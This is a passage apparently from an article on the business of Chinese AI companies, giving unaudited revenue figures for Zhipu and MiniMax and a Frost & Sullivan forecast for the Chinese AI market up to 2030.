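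The latest company estimates suggest that growth continued after June. Zhipu has announced annual recurring revenue of $1.8 billion, and MiniMax's rose from $150 million in February to $800 million in August, according to 张. At $1.8 billion a year, Zhipu would bring in about as much revenue in a month as it did in the first half. Neither company's figures are audited or separate Chinese customers from foreign ones.

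For businesses and developers, the 2026 figures favour the explanation based on better models. Consumers show much less sign of a change, and Frost & Sullivan didn't forecast one. It expected the Chinese market to reach 101 billion yuan by 2030, 19 times its size in 2024, with individuals still paying only about 11 per cent of the total.
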